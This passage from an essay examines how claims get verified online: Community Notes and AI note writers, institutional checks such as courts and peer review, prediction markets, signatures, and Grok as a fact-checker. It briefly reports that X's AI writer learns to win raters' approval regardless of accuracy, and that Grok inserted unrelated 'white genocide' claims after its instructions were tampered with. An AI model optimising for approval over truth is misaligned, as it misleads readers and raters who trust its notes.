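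Another solution, proposed by Laprevotte, is to show a note if the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence behind several notes that X has already shown. "Stronger" means at least as much support and no more opposition on each political side, along with enough raters from both. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have shown 35,945 that X didn't, and raters judged those about as good as the notes that only X's rule would have shown. The rule would help less with speed, since notes that both rules approved would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

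More ratings won't get a note shown if the two sides disagree about it. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US election never appeared. ISD suspects that people trust notes partly because they rarely take sides on anything divisive, so showing more of them on contested subjects might reduce that trust.

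A divide over trust in institutions may matter as well as the one between left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and allowed each rater two positions instead of one. The first position again matched left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little political division, X had shown 71.5% of those that also caused little division over trust, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most division over trust.

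If two conservatives, one who trusts the health authorities and one who doesn't, both approve of a note about vaccines, they have bridged a real disagreement. But a model that places raters along a single political line puts them at the same point, so their agreement doesn't raise the note's score. Even so, the notes in question scored just as low when Andreou and Sirivianos allowed for the second divide, so adding a second line to the model would not by itself get them published. Some may also have been worse notes. Somebody has to decide which disagreements a note should be required to bridge, and each extra requirement would hide more notes.

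Organised groups can also get notes removed. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes an account called Shadow of Ezra, which claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. A note refuting this appeared after about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note was no longer shown. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this, but simulations suggest that 5% to 20% of raters can suppress a note if they coordinate. Getting a bad note shown is harder, since the attackers need approval from both sides. They could still vote with one side on subjects they don't care about, so that their votes on subjects they do care about count as that side's approval.

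The system also depends on volunteers, and fewer of the new ones stay. In a typical month, about 40,000 people write at least one note, and around 600,000 write or rate notes. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether having a first note published encourages people to continue, by comparing writers whose notes scored just above 0.40 with those whose notes fell just short. An earlier version of their work found a benefit, but with data up to June 2026 the effect is unclear.

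### When machines write and people rate

In 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a proposal co-written by X staff, suggested letting both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer that September. In the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, eight automated accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes X showed.

The largest AI writer belongs to X itself. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that it wrote 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. It uses several accounts, so some of the eight that Indicator counted may have been the same system. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

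X's writer starts with posts that users have requested notes on or questioned in other ways, such as by asking X's chatbot whether they are true. One model estimates which posts are likely to end up with a note. Other models research the claim and draft several notes, and further models reject drafts that look unlikely to win approval. After submission, another model tracks the ratings and deletes notes that seem to be failing, sometimes after only three or four people have rated them. Early deletion saves raters' time but gives the first few raters a lot of influence.

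There are three main comparisons of AI and human notes:

| | Period | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purnell | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Miller and colleagues | June 2026 | 41% of notes written, 52% of notes shown (X's own writer) | – |

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the free-market think tank R Street, compared all the notes written by AI with all those written by people, whatever the subject. AI writers can respond only to posts that users have already flagged, and they can choose the promising ones, so their success partly reflects their choice of posts. They also did better on political subjects, where 15.8% of their notes were shown, compared with 5.7% of those written by people.

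In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) avoided most of this problem by running their own AI writer and comparing its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X showed the AI notes less often, but they usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings, a median of 22 against 51 for the human notes. Raters liked the AI notes better, by about ten percentage points among those near the political centre. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, especially on the right. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored slightly higher. This comparison is better evidence about quality than the share of notes shown.

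All three studies measured approval rather than accuracy, though. Purnell's data comes closest to measuring accuracy, because raters who reject a note can give reasons. By his figures, raters marked AI notes "incorrect" in about 10% of all ratings and human notes in about 11%. Their most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one.

Leaving the rating to people lets them reject any note, but they have to watch for a different problem when an AI writes it. A volunteer's false note is usually a mistake, whereas X's AI writer learns from past ratings which notes people on both sides find helpful, so over time it should get better at winning approval whether or not it gets more accurate. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. AI notes on X are longer than human ones and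 carry more links, 2.2 on average against 1.4. The links help raters who open them, but for those who don't, they may only make the note look well supported.

A system that writes half of the visible notes can also repeat one mistake under hundreds of posts, whereas thousands of volunteers make different mistakes. Raters from opposite sides will catch the repeated mistake if it offends either side. They are less likely to catch a plausible error on a subject neither side knows much about, as in the Great Wall example.

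X limits how many notes each AI writer may submit a day and raises the limit as the writer's net success rate rises. A writer with a rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, while one at 20% may submit 500. This discourages spam, but it also gives developers a reason to avoid true corrections that will divide people, although Purnell's figures for political notes suggest that they haven't avoided politics altogether.

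Arora and colleagues point out that raters are now the scarce resource. X's AI writer uses them sparingly, since its notes take 22% of all ratings but make up 52% of visible notes. People and AI also still write notes on partly different posts. In June, 42% of the posts with a visible note had no human-written proposal, and 30% had no AI-written one. Miller and colleagues infer from the first figure that contributors were satisfied with the AI notes. It is equally possible that some saw no point in competing.

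### Notes on Facebook and Instagram

Meta's version follows the same principle. *Community Notes*, Meta's page on the feature, explains that each note must include a link. A published note doesn't reduce the post's reach, so any fall in sharing must come from readers' own decisions. Meta also notifies some of the people who had already commented on or reposted the post. This should recover part of the effect lost when a note appears late, though Meta gives no figures.

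By September 2026, Meta had published notes only in the United States. It was starting tests in sixteen Latin American countries, where contributors could sign up, but it was keeping its professional fact-checkers there until it was satisfied with the results. Laprevotte reports that Meta had published 6% of proposed notes, a smaller share than X had.

Meta's notes had little overlap with professional fact-checks on Instagram. The fact-checked posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election, according to Indicator. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, worries that the most important claims, especially polarising ones, go without notes. The bridging rule would produce that pattern even if contributors wrote excellent notes. Meta replies that its programme is new and needs time. Outsiders can't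 easily tell which explanation is right because Meta, unlike X, hasn't released its algorithm and ratings.

### What the rule did to the raters

People might rate a note differently if they know it needs support from both sides. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared contributors' behaviour in the eight months before Twitter dropped majority rule with the seven months after. A measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.740 to 0.649. It also fell among contributors active in both periods, so newcomers don't fully explain the drop.

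The share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, but these followed party lines less closely. Bertani and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have been trying to earn the right to write notes. A rater can justify rating a note "not helpful" by finding one flaw, but has to check the sources to rate it "helpful".

It is less clear whether the notes improved. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but this difference could be due to chance. The study also can't separate the effect of the new rule from the effects of everything else that changed on Twitter in 2022.

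Rewarding contributors for matching the outcome gives them a reason to mark down a note they think is true but expect to fail. Alimohammadi and colleagues, cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, argue that this kind of moderation pushes minority raters towards the majority's view, and propose weighting raters by their proven reliability instead. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, a strong wish to conform made scientists' collective choices little better than random. Contributors rate notes before they know the outcome, which limits the damage, but they can often guess what it will be.

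### Bridging a whole feed

Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn generalised the idea in 2023 as bridging-based ranking, which could order whole feeds.

Suppose 30% of left-leaning viewers and 2% of right-leaning viewers would like post C, while 9% of each group would like post D. A feed that ranks by predicted likes would show C first to left-leaning viewers. A simple bridging rule could instead score each post by the lower of its two percentages. D would then score 9 and C would score 2, so everyone would see D first.

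This would reduce the reward for attacking the other side. It might also keep people from seeing mostly their own side's views, which is the risk in Milli and colleagues' alternative ranking. But a like is weaker evidence than a rating of helpfulness. Contributors judge whether a note corrects a post, while people like posts for reasons such as humor or flattery, and even a puppy photo can get likes from both sides.

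A mistake also does more harm in a feed than in a notes system. A true note that fails to win over both sides leaves the post uncorrected, whereas a bridging feed shows an accurate report of a politician's corruption to fewer people if it fails to win over his supporters. A group that needs to hear unwelcome evidence could end up more polite but worse informed. A platform could reduce this risk by making bridging one of several terms in the score, but it would have to choose the weight. Bridging also would not have stopped the tobacco industry's selective sharing in the 1950s, which misled people without dividing them by party.

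In a related experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved them down for some participants and up for others. Seeing less of this material warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by about the same amount. The method judged posts by their content, whereas bridging in the strict sense judges them by who approves of them. The result shows that reordering a feed can reduce hostility a little within days, but the main outcome was people's feelings about their opponents, not the accuracy of their beliefs.

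## Institutions that test claims before others rely on them

A Community Note needs approval from people on both sides, but its accuracy depends mostly on the sources its writer used, and somebody had to test what those sources report. Institutional verification does this testing by an organised procedure with known rules, qualified checkers and a cost for error. A good procedure has five working parts:

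- The checkers know enough about the subject to notice a mistake.
- They have a duty to hear the other side.
- They publish their reasons, so that outsiders can look for flaws.
- People who make errors pay for them, in money, reputation or work.
- There is a known way to correct a verdict that turns out to be wrong.

Official statements often lack some of these parts. The police in Southport had the suspect in custody, so they were well placed to know that the name online was false. But the law stopped them from publishing the right name, so they said the online name was false without giving the evidence, and people who distrusted the police had no way to check.

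### Rauch's funnel

The best-known recent defence of such institutions is *The Constitution of Knowledge* (2018), an essay that the American journalist Jonathan Rauch later expanded into a book. Rauch compares them to a funnel. At the wide end, millions of people put forward ideas, and nobody may censor them. Critics then look for errors, and nearly every idea fails. The few that pass reach textbooks, courtrooms and front pages, sometimes years later. People may still believe ideas that failed, but they can't expect anyone else to publish or act on them. Rauch includes journalism, the courts, law enforcement and intelligence work in this system as well as science.

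*How to seek truth*, the Washington Examiner's review of the book, identifies its two basic rules. The first is that "no one gets the final say", so critics may reopen any question. The second is that "no one has personal authority", so a claim needs checking whoever makes it. For example, Linus Pauling's Nobel Prize in chemistry did not excuse his wild claims about vitamin C.

A ranked feed lets claims bypass the funnel, because a post can reach millions of people before any critic has looked at it. In a passage quoted in the economist Arnold Kling's Econlib review, Rauch complains that the platforms' measures were "sensitive to popularity but indifferent to truth". Kling agrees with him about social media but thinks he ignores decay inside the institutions. When the *New York Times* passed five million subscriptions, Rauch took it as a sign that people will pay for reliable news. Kling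 thinks the paper more likely gained subscribers by starting to sell opposition to Donald Trump. Rauch's essay had already conceded that journalism leans left and that many scientific findings fail to replicate. He wanted to repair the institutions, whereas Kling wants new ones.

A review in Tablet gives a more specific example of decay. The US Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, sampled the FBI's applications for surveillance warrants and found that agents had routinely ignored the procedures meant to keep the evidence accurate. An official checker did catch them, as Rauch could answer, but the court had already approved the warrants. It normally hears only from the government in such cases, so no opponent was there to find the mistakes. That makes it a much weaker check than an ordinary trial, which suggests judging an institution by the safeguards it has in a given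 case.

Other critics object to the authority Rauch gives the system. He calls it "the only legitimate validator of knowledge", which The Bulwark's *The Limits of Liberal Science* finds hard to reconcile with his praise of pluralism, though he applies the claim only to public decisions, not private belief. *Jeff Frenkiewich reviews The Constitution of Knowledge* (2021) argues that a right to speak does little for people nobody listens to. Rauch points to gay Americans, who eventually won the argument, but Frenkiewich thinks it unacceptable to make people wait two centuries. His objection is about justice, but ignoring a group also harms accuracy, because checkers who never hear from its members will keep repeating mistakes about them.

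### Four procedures and their errors

Courts, scientific journals, fact-checkers and Wikipedia all test claims, but they divide the work differently.

| Procedure | Who checks | Who can object | Who pays for an error | Route to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court trial | A judge, often with a jury | The opposing side, by questioning witnesses | Witnesses who lie risk prosecution | Appeal |
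| Peer review | Usually two or three specialists | The authors, in a reply to the reviewers | Mainly the authors, in reputation | Correction, retraction or a repeat of the study |
| Fact-checking | Journalists and their editors | The person who made the claim | The organisation, which can lose its certification | A published correction |
| Wikipedia | Any editor | Any other editor | Editors who break the rules can lose the right to edit | A new edit, often within minutes |

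**Courts** have the strongest duty to hear the other side. Lawyers question each other's witnesses, judges exclude some kinds of unreliable evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Because that standard is high, an acquittal does not show that the accusation was false. Courts also convict innocent people. Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death in the United States were innocent. Nobody has an equally good estimate for lesser crimes, where convictions get less scrutiny after the verdict.

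Exonerations show how trials go wrong. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* records 147 in the United States that year. Perjury or false accusations played a part in 72% of them and official misconduct in 71%, according to MSUToday (2025), and mistaken witnesses in 26%. The registry also found an inadequate defence in 33% and false or misleading forensic evidence in 29%. These percentages cover only proven errors, so they don't measure how often courts err, but they do show that a trial depends heavily on honest officials and a competent defence. The 147 people lost a total of 1,980 years in prison, or about 13 years each, before they were exonerated.

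**Peer review** is a weaker test than many people assume. A journal's editor sends a paper to a few specialists, who judge whether its methods support its conclusions. These reviewers rarely repeat the experiment and often don't see the data. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* by planting nine major errors in a paper. The average reviewer found 2.6 of them. If three such reviewers worked independently, they would still miss about 36% of the errors. In practice they would miss more, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

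Repeating a study is a better test but takes far longer. In 2015 a large team repeated 100 published psychology studies. Statistically significant effects were reported in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original was wrong, since the repeat can miss a real effect. Still, anyone who treated publication in a good journal as proof would have been wrong very often.

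**Fact-checkers** choose a claim, collect evidence, rate the claim and publish an article after editors review it. The International Fact-Checking Network certifies organisations that meet its standards on fairness, openness about sources and funding, and corrections. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand found that fact-checkers who rated the same 100 posts agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. If each post had exactly one right rating, at least one of two checkers would be wrong whenever they disagreed, so their average error rate would be at least 18%. This calculation counts even a disagreement between neighbouring ratings, such as "false" and "partly false", as an error. Fact-checkers can also mislead by their choice of claims. An organisation that checked only one party's falsehoods could get every rating right and still give readers a distorted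 picture, as selective sharing does.

**Wikipedia** requires its editors to show that a reputable published source supports each statement, not to establish for themselves that it is true, and bars them from adding original research. This lets strangers settle arguments without knowing one another's qualifications. In 2005 the journal *Nature* had experts review 42 pairs of science articles, who found about four inaccuracies per article in Wikipedia and three in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, though *Britannica* disputed the method.

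The same rule makes Wikipedia repeat its sources' mistakes and omissions. In May 2018 a volunteer rejected a draft article on the physicist Donna Strickland because its references did not show that she was notable enough. She won a Nobel Prize that October. At the end of 2024 only 20% of Wikipedia's biographies were about women, according to *Community Notes*, a study by Elizabeth Stewart and colleagues that compares Wikipedia with X's system. The rule also excludes knowledge passed on by word of mouth.

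### What volunteers borrow

Volunteers who write notes on X mostly rely on work that institutions have done. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, cite an earlier count in which 55% of the links in notes led to news sites, 18% to research, 9% to encyclopaedias and only 1.2% to fact-checkers.

Borenstein and colleagues thought the last figure was too low, partly because the earlier count had classed newspapers' fact-checking departments as news. From 1.5 million notes, they kept the 664,000 in English that disputed a post and weren't about adverts or scams. At least 5% of these linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes that X showed as helpful and 1% among those that raters rejected. Notes cited fact-checkers about twice as often when the post belonged to a broader narrative or conspiracy theory, which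 is hard for a volunteer to rebut in a few lines.

The study concludes that successful community moderation "heavily relies" on professional fact-checkers. That is too strong if it refers only to links, since 93% of the helpful notes didn't link to a fact-check. But counting links misses some of the fact-checkers' influence, because a volunteer may learn from a fact-check that a photograph is ten years old and then link to the original photograph instead.

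Stewart and colleagues counted links in notes in all languages, but only links to organisations the network had certified. They found such links in 3.2% of notes. X showed 12.7% of those notes and 8.1% of the rest. The links may not explain the difference, because professional fact-checkers tend to choose claims they can clearly disprove, and notes about such claims should do well anyway. In Italian, 11.2% of notes cited a certified fact-checker, and those notes did slightly worse than average.

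Fact-checking is now losing funding. After Meta announced the end of its American programme, 30% of fact-checking organisations expected to publish less, 29% expected to cut jobs and 8% thought they might close. About three quarters of certified organisations had received money from Meta. The direct loss to notes in English may be small, because 59 certified organisations publish mainly in English, but another 24 languages have only one each. In Norwegian, 6.7% of notes cite a certified fact-checker, and three quarters of those cite the only Norwegian one.

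Volunteers could take over some of the work, but not easily. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) points out that volunteers work unpaid for profitable companies, without the training and psychological support that professionals get for dealing with violent material. Some checks also require getting an answer from a ministry by phone, which is easier for a known organisation than for an anonymous contributor.

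### Putting a price on mistakes

Most people who spread a false claim lose nothing by it. Prediction markets are meant to change this by having people bet on what will happen. A typical contract pays $1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 60 cents, a trader who thinks the event has an 80% chance expects to gain 20 cents on average by buying, but will lose 60 cents if the event doesn't occur. Purchases push the price up, so the price serves as a rough estimate of the event's probability. The risk of losing money gives people who know nothing about the event a reason to stay out.

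Markets can also help check science. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) let researchers bet on whether 41 psychology findings would hold up when other teams repeated the studies. The final market prices predicted the right outcome 71% of the time, compared with 58% for a survey of the same researchers taken beforehand. Such prices are useful for deciding which studies to repeat first, but the bets could not be paid out until someone had repeated the studies.

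Every prediction market depends on an outside verifier. In 2025 traders on Polymarket, a large betting site, staked more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. The holders of a digital token, who settle the site's disputes, decided that it wasn't one. The traders had bet on an event without an agreed way of finding out whether it had happened. Markets are also little help with claims that nobody will ever settle, such as explanations of why crime fell in the 1990s.

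He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility Governance*, propose a system for cases where the truth emerges slowly. Each participant has a credibility score, c, and a participant's influence is proportional to e²ᶜ, so small differences in credibility can in principle become large differences in influence. The score changes each round as follows:

new c = old c + 0.1 × ΔΘ × e^(−0.5r)

Θ measures how fast credible support for an option is growing, ΔΘ is the change in Θ since the last round, and r is the option's current share of support. People who back an option before it becomes popular therefore gain more. A separate penalty applies to an option whose support surges among people with low credibility.

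He and his colleagues tested this on 100 simulated people run by language models, who chose between two scientific theories over 30 rounds. Seventy initially favoured the false theory. Under Credibility Governance, the group moved steadily to the true one and recovered fastest after a burst of misinformation. When the same group used simple upvotes, or gave more influence to those with larger stakes, early popularity pulled the group further from the truth. Participants who saw the evidence but not one another's votes improved slowly.

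The reward goes to people who back what later gains support, whether or not it is true. In the simulation, the true theory tended to gain support because it made faster progress and everyone could see some of that progress. The starting conditions also helped, because the ten participants with very high conviction all favoured the true theory. A real movement would have stubborn believers on the wrong side too.

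It is also hard to see why the group would do far worse without credibility updates, as He and colleagues report. With the published settings, if an option's support rises from 30% to 40% in the first round, Θ rises by 0.04 and each supporter's credibility by about 0.003, which increases their influence by only 0.7%. If support then levels off, Θ falls and supporters lose some of that gain.

The system did better than its rivals against several kinds of simulated attacker, but when the evidence was very noisy, every method's performance fell towards chance. He and colleagues did not test people who earn credibility honestly and then use it to spread one important lie, or groups that bribe members to shift their votes together. They suggest testing the system next on records from forecasting contests, peer review and online forums.

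### What a signature proves

Another approach is to record where a file came from. Under the C2PA standard, which many camera and software companies support, a camera can attach a signed record to each photograph. The camera calculates a short code from the image data and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm the signature. If somebody later alters the image, the code no longer matches. Editing software can add its own signed entry listing the changes.

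A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since someone with that key signed it, but it does not show that the caption is true. A genuine photograph of a riot in 2011 will still pass the test when somebody posts it as news from this morning, though the recorded date may show that it is old. A camera can also sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen. If the device has a security flaw, its signatures may be unreliable. In 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an image that it had not taken, and Nikon had to revoke its certificates.

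Most images have no such record, and people often remove one unknowingly, for instance by taking a screenshot. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of forgery, and readers could easily give it too much weight, as they do with missing warning labels. For text, a signature identifies the author. A signature would have helped investigators trace the false name in Southport, but Channel3 Now could have signed its article too.

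### Asking Grok

Since March 2025, anyone on X has been able to tag Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, under a post and ask whether it is true. Renault and colleagues collected 1.67 million English requests for fact-checks to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, from February to September of that year. On the 100 posts that human fact-checkers had also rated, Grok's ratings matched theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, so the bots did somewhat worse than a second human checker would. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly, outside X, came close enough to the human figure that the difference could be due to chance. Newer models probably do better than these 2025 ones.

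Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both judged. In 13.6% of cases, one rated a claim true and the other rated it false, so a user who dislikes one bot's answer may get one they prefer from the other. Republicans were much more likely to ask Grok, and Democrats to ask Perplexity.

Breaking news is harder to check because there may be nothing reliable for a model to find. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's replies during the fighting that June. Asked about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, Grok sometimes confirmed the damage and sometimes denied it, within minutes. Li and Bakker's AI writer had a similar weakness. Raters much preferred its notes to human ones on health and conspiracy theories, but only slightly or not at all on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suggest it works best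 where authoritative sources already exist. If so, AI checkers also depend on the institutions whose funding is shrinking.

Accurate ratings don't always help readers. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which an early version of ChatGPT correctly identified most false headlines, yet people who saw its verdicts became no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and false headlines more when it was unsure. In a study of 1,592 Americans two years later, Renault and colleagues found that participants' beliefs did become more accurate, by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checks. But when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, their reaction depended on their political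 party.

Studies disagree about whether Grok is displacing Community Notes. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first three months. Grok typically replied in under three minutes, while the first helpful note on a post took a median of 21 hours. But the median reply got only 44 views, so it reached few people beyond the person who asked. Posts that drew more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get a helpful note, and Bobek and colleagues conclude that the two systems complement each other.

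Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared activity after Grok's launch with a projection of the earlier trend. Indicator reports that they found fewer contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes than the trend predicted. Bobek and colleagues' comparison could not have detected such a decline, because people who stop writing notes when Grok seems to do the job stop on every post, including those where nobody asked Grok anything. Zhou and Hou's method, however, cannot separate Grok's effect from that of anything else that changed that spring. It seems more likely than not that Grok displaced some of this activity, but neither study settles the question.

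AI-written notes may partly make up for any lost volunteers. In a study for the R Street Institute, Purnell (2026) calculates that each AI-written note X showed took 304 ratings, compared with 908 for each human-written note.

### Whom to defer to

Most people cannot repeat a laboratory's experiment or question a witness, so verification helps them only if they accept someone else's verdict. Suppose three people each think a rumour has a 50% chance of being true, and an official institution then declares it false. Asha believes the institution is right 95% of the time, so her estimate falls to 5%. Ben thinks it would deny the rumour whether or not it was true, so he stays at 50%. Carl thinks it is right only 40% of the time on such matters, so his estimate rises to 60%. If the institution gathered better evidence, Ben and Carl would not change their estimates unless that evidence also gave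 them a reason to change their opinion of the institution.

Jasanoff (2022), in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, argues that experts have to earn acceptance much as politicians do, by respecting different standpoints and following procedures that their society recognises. Simply insisting on the authority of science will not persuade people who feel that the experts don't speak for them. This is a good account of why people accept a verdict, but a committee that the public accepts can still be wrong about a virus.

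People who do defer to a trusted checker face another risk, because whoever gains control of it can mislead all of them at once. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed because the replies were absurd, but they might have missed a subtler change, especially as people tend to keep trusting an AI adviser until they get feedback that it is wrong. A court or a journal is harder to capture this way, because many people with different interests have to go along with it.

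Citizens' assemblies are one response to both problems. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery to hear evidence, question experts and reach conclusions together. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen voters have spent several days examining a ballot measure and then written a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet. Research by Kristinn Már and John Gastil found that reading the statement made voters' factual beliefs about a measure more accurate, even when the facts were unwelcome to their side. Ben and Carl might listen to people like themselves who had no career at stake, and a lottery makes it hard to know in advance whom to bribe.

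But the panel's members are not experts, so they depend on witnesses whom somebody has to choose. The members face no consequences for a mistake, and the panel has usually disbanded before anyone discovers it. An assembly also takes months to organise. It could decide how a platform should treat disputed medical claims, or audit a sample of a fact-checker's ratings, but it could not have answered a rumour on the afternoon of a riot.

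### When the dissenters were right

In late March 2020, the World Health Organization mistakenly announced that COVID-19 was not airborne, which is a hard case for anyone defending institutions. Official guidance assumed that the virus travelled mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground, and that only particles smaller than 5 microns float. Physicists who study aerosols knew that much larger particles can float too. They could also point to a choir practice in Washington State that March, after which 53 of the 61 people present had confirmed or probable COVID-19.

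On 3 April a group of 36 specialists, led by the physicist Lidia Morawska, put their case to the organisation in a video meeting but failed to persuade it. Others, including the engineer Linsey Marr and the chemist Jose-Luis Jimenez, made the same case on Twitter for months. In July, 239 scientists backed an open letter in a medical journal. The organisation then accepted that airborne spread was possible in crowded indoor spaces. It did not plainly call the virus airborne on its main public page about transmission until December 2021, 21 months after the original statement, and in the meantime many people disinfected their shopping and kept their windows shut.

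The WHO had qualified staff, but its advisers on this subject came mainly from hospital infection control, so it lacked some of the expertise the question required. It met with the critics but did not have to answer them in public. Its original message gave a reason, that the droplets were too heavy to hang in the air, but no evidence. Nobody faced obvious consequences for the mistake, and the correction came in stages that most people never noticed. The dissenters met more of the conditions for verification than the WHO did. They signed their names, published their evidence and exposed it to specialists who could have proved them wrong. Twitter helped them find allies and reach journalists, and the journals let others check the argument.

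Strict deference to official statements would have made things worse. In April 2020 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said that videos contradicting the WHO's recommendations would break the site's rules. A platform that applied such a rule to every official statement would have removed the aerosol scientists' correct account along with claims that phone masts cause COVID-19.

This doesn't mean readers should side with dissenters. Suppose that people online challenge an institution on 100 questions and are right about 5. A reader who always trusts the institution makes 5 mistakes, and one who always trusts the dissenters makes 95. Now suppose the reader considers only challenges from named specialists who have published their evidence and won support from others in the field. If 4 of the 5 correct challenges and 6 of the 95 mistaken ones meet this standard, 40% of the challenges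 that remain are right. That is too few to justify switching sides automatically, but more than enough to justify reopening the question and requiring the institution to answer these challenges in public.
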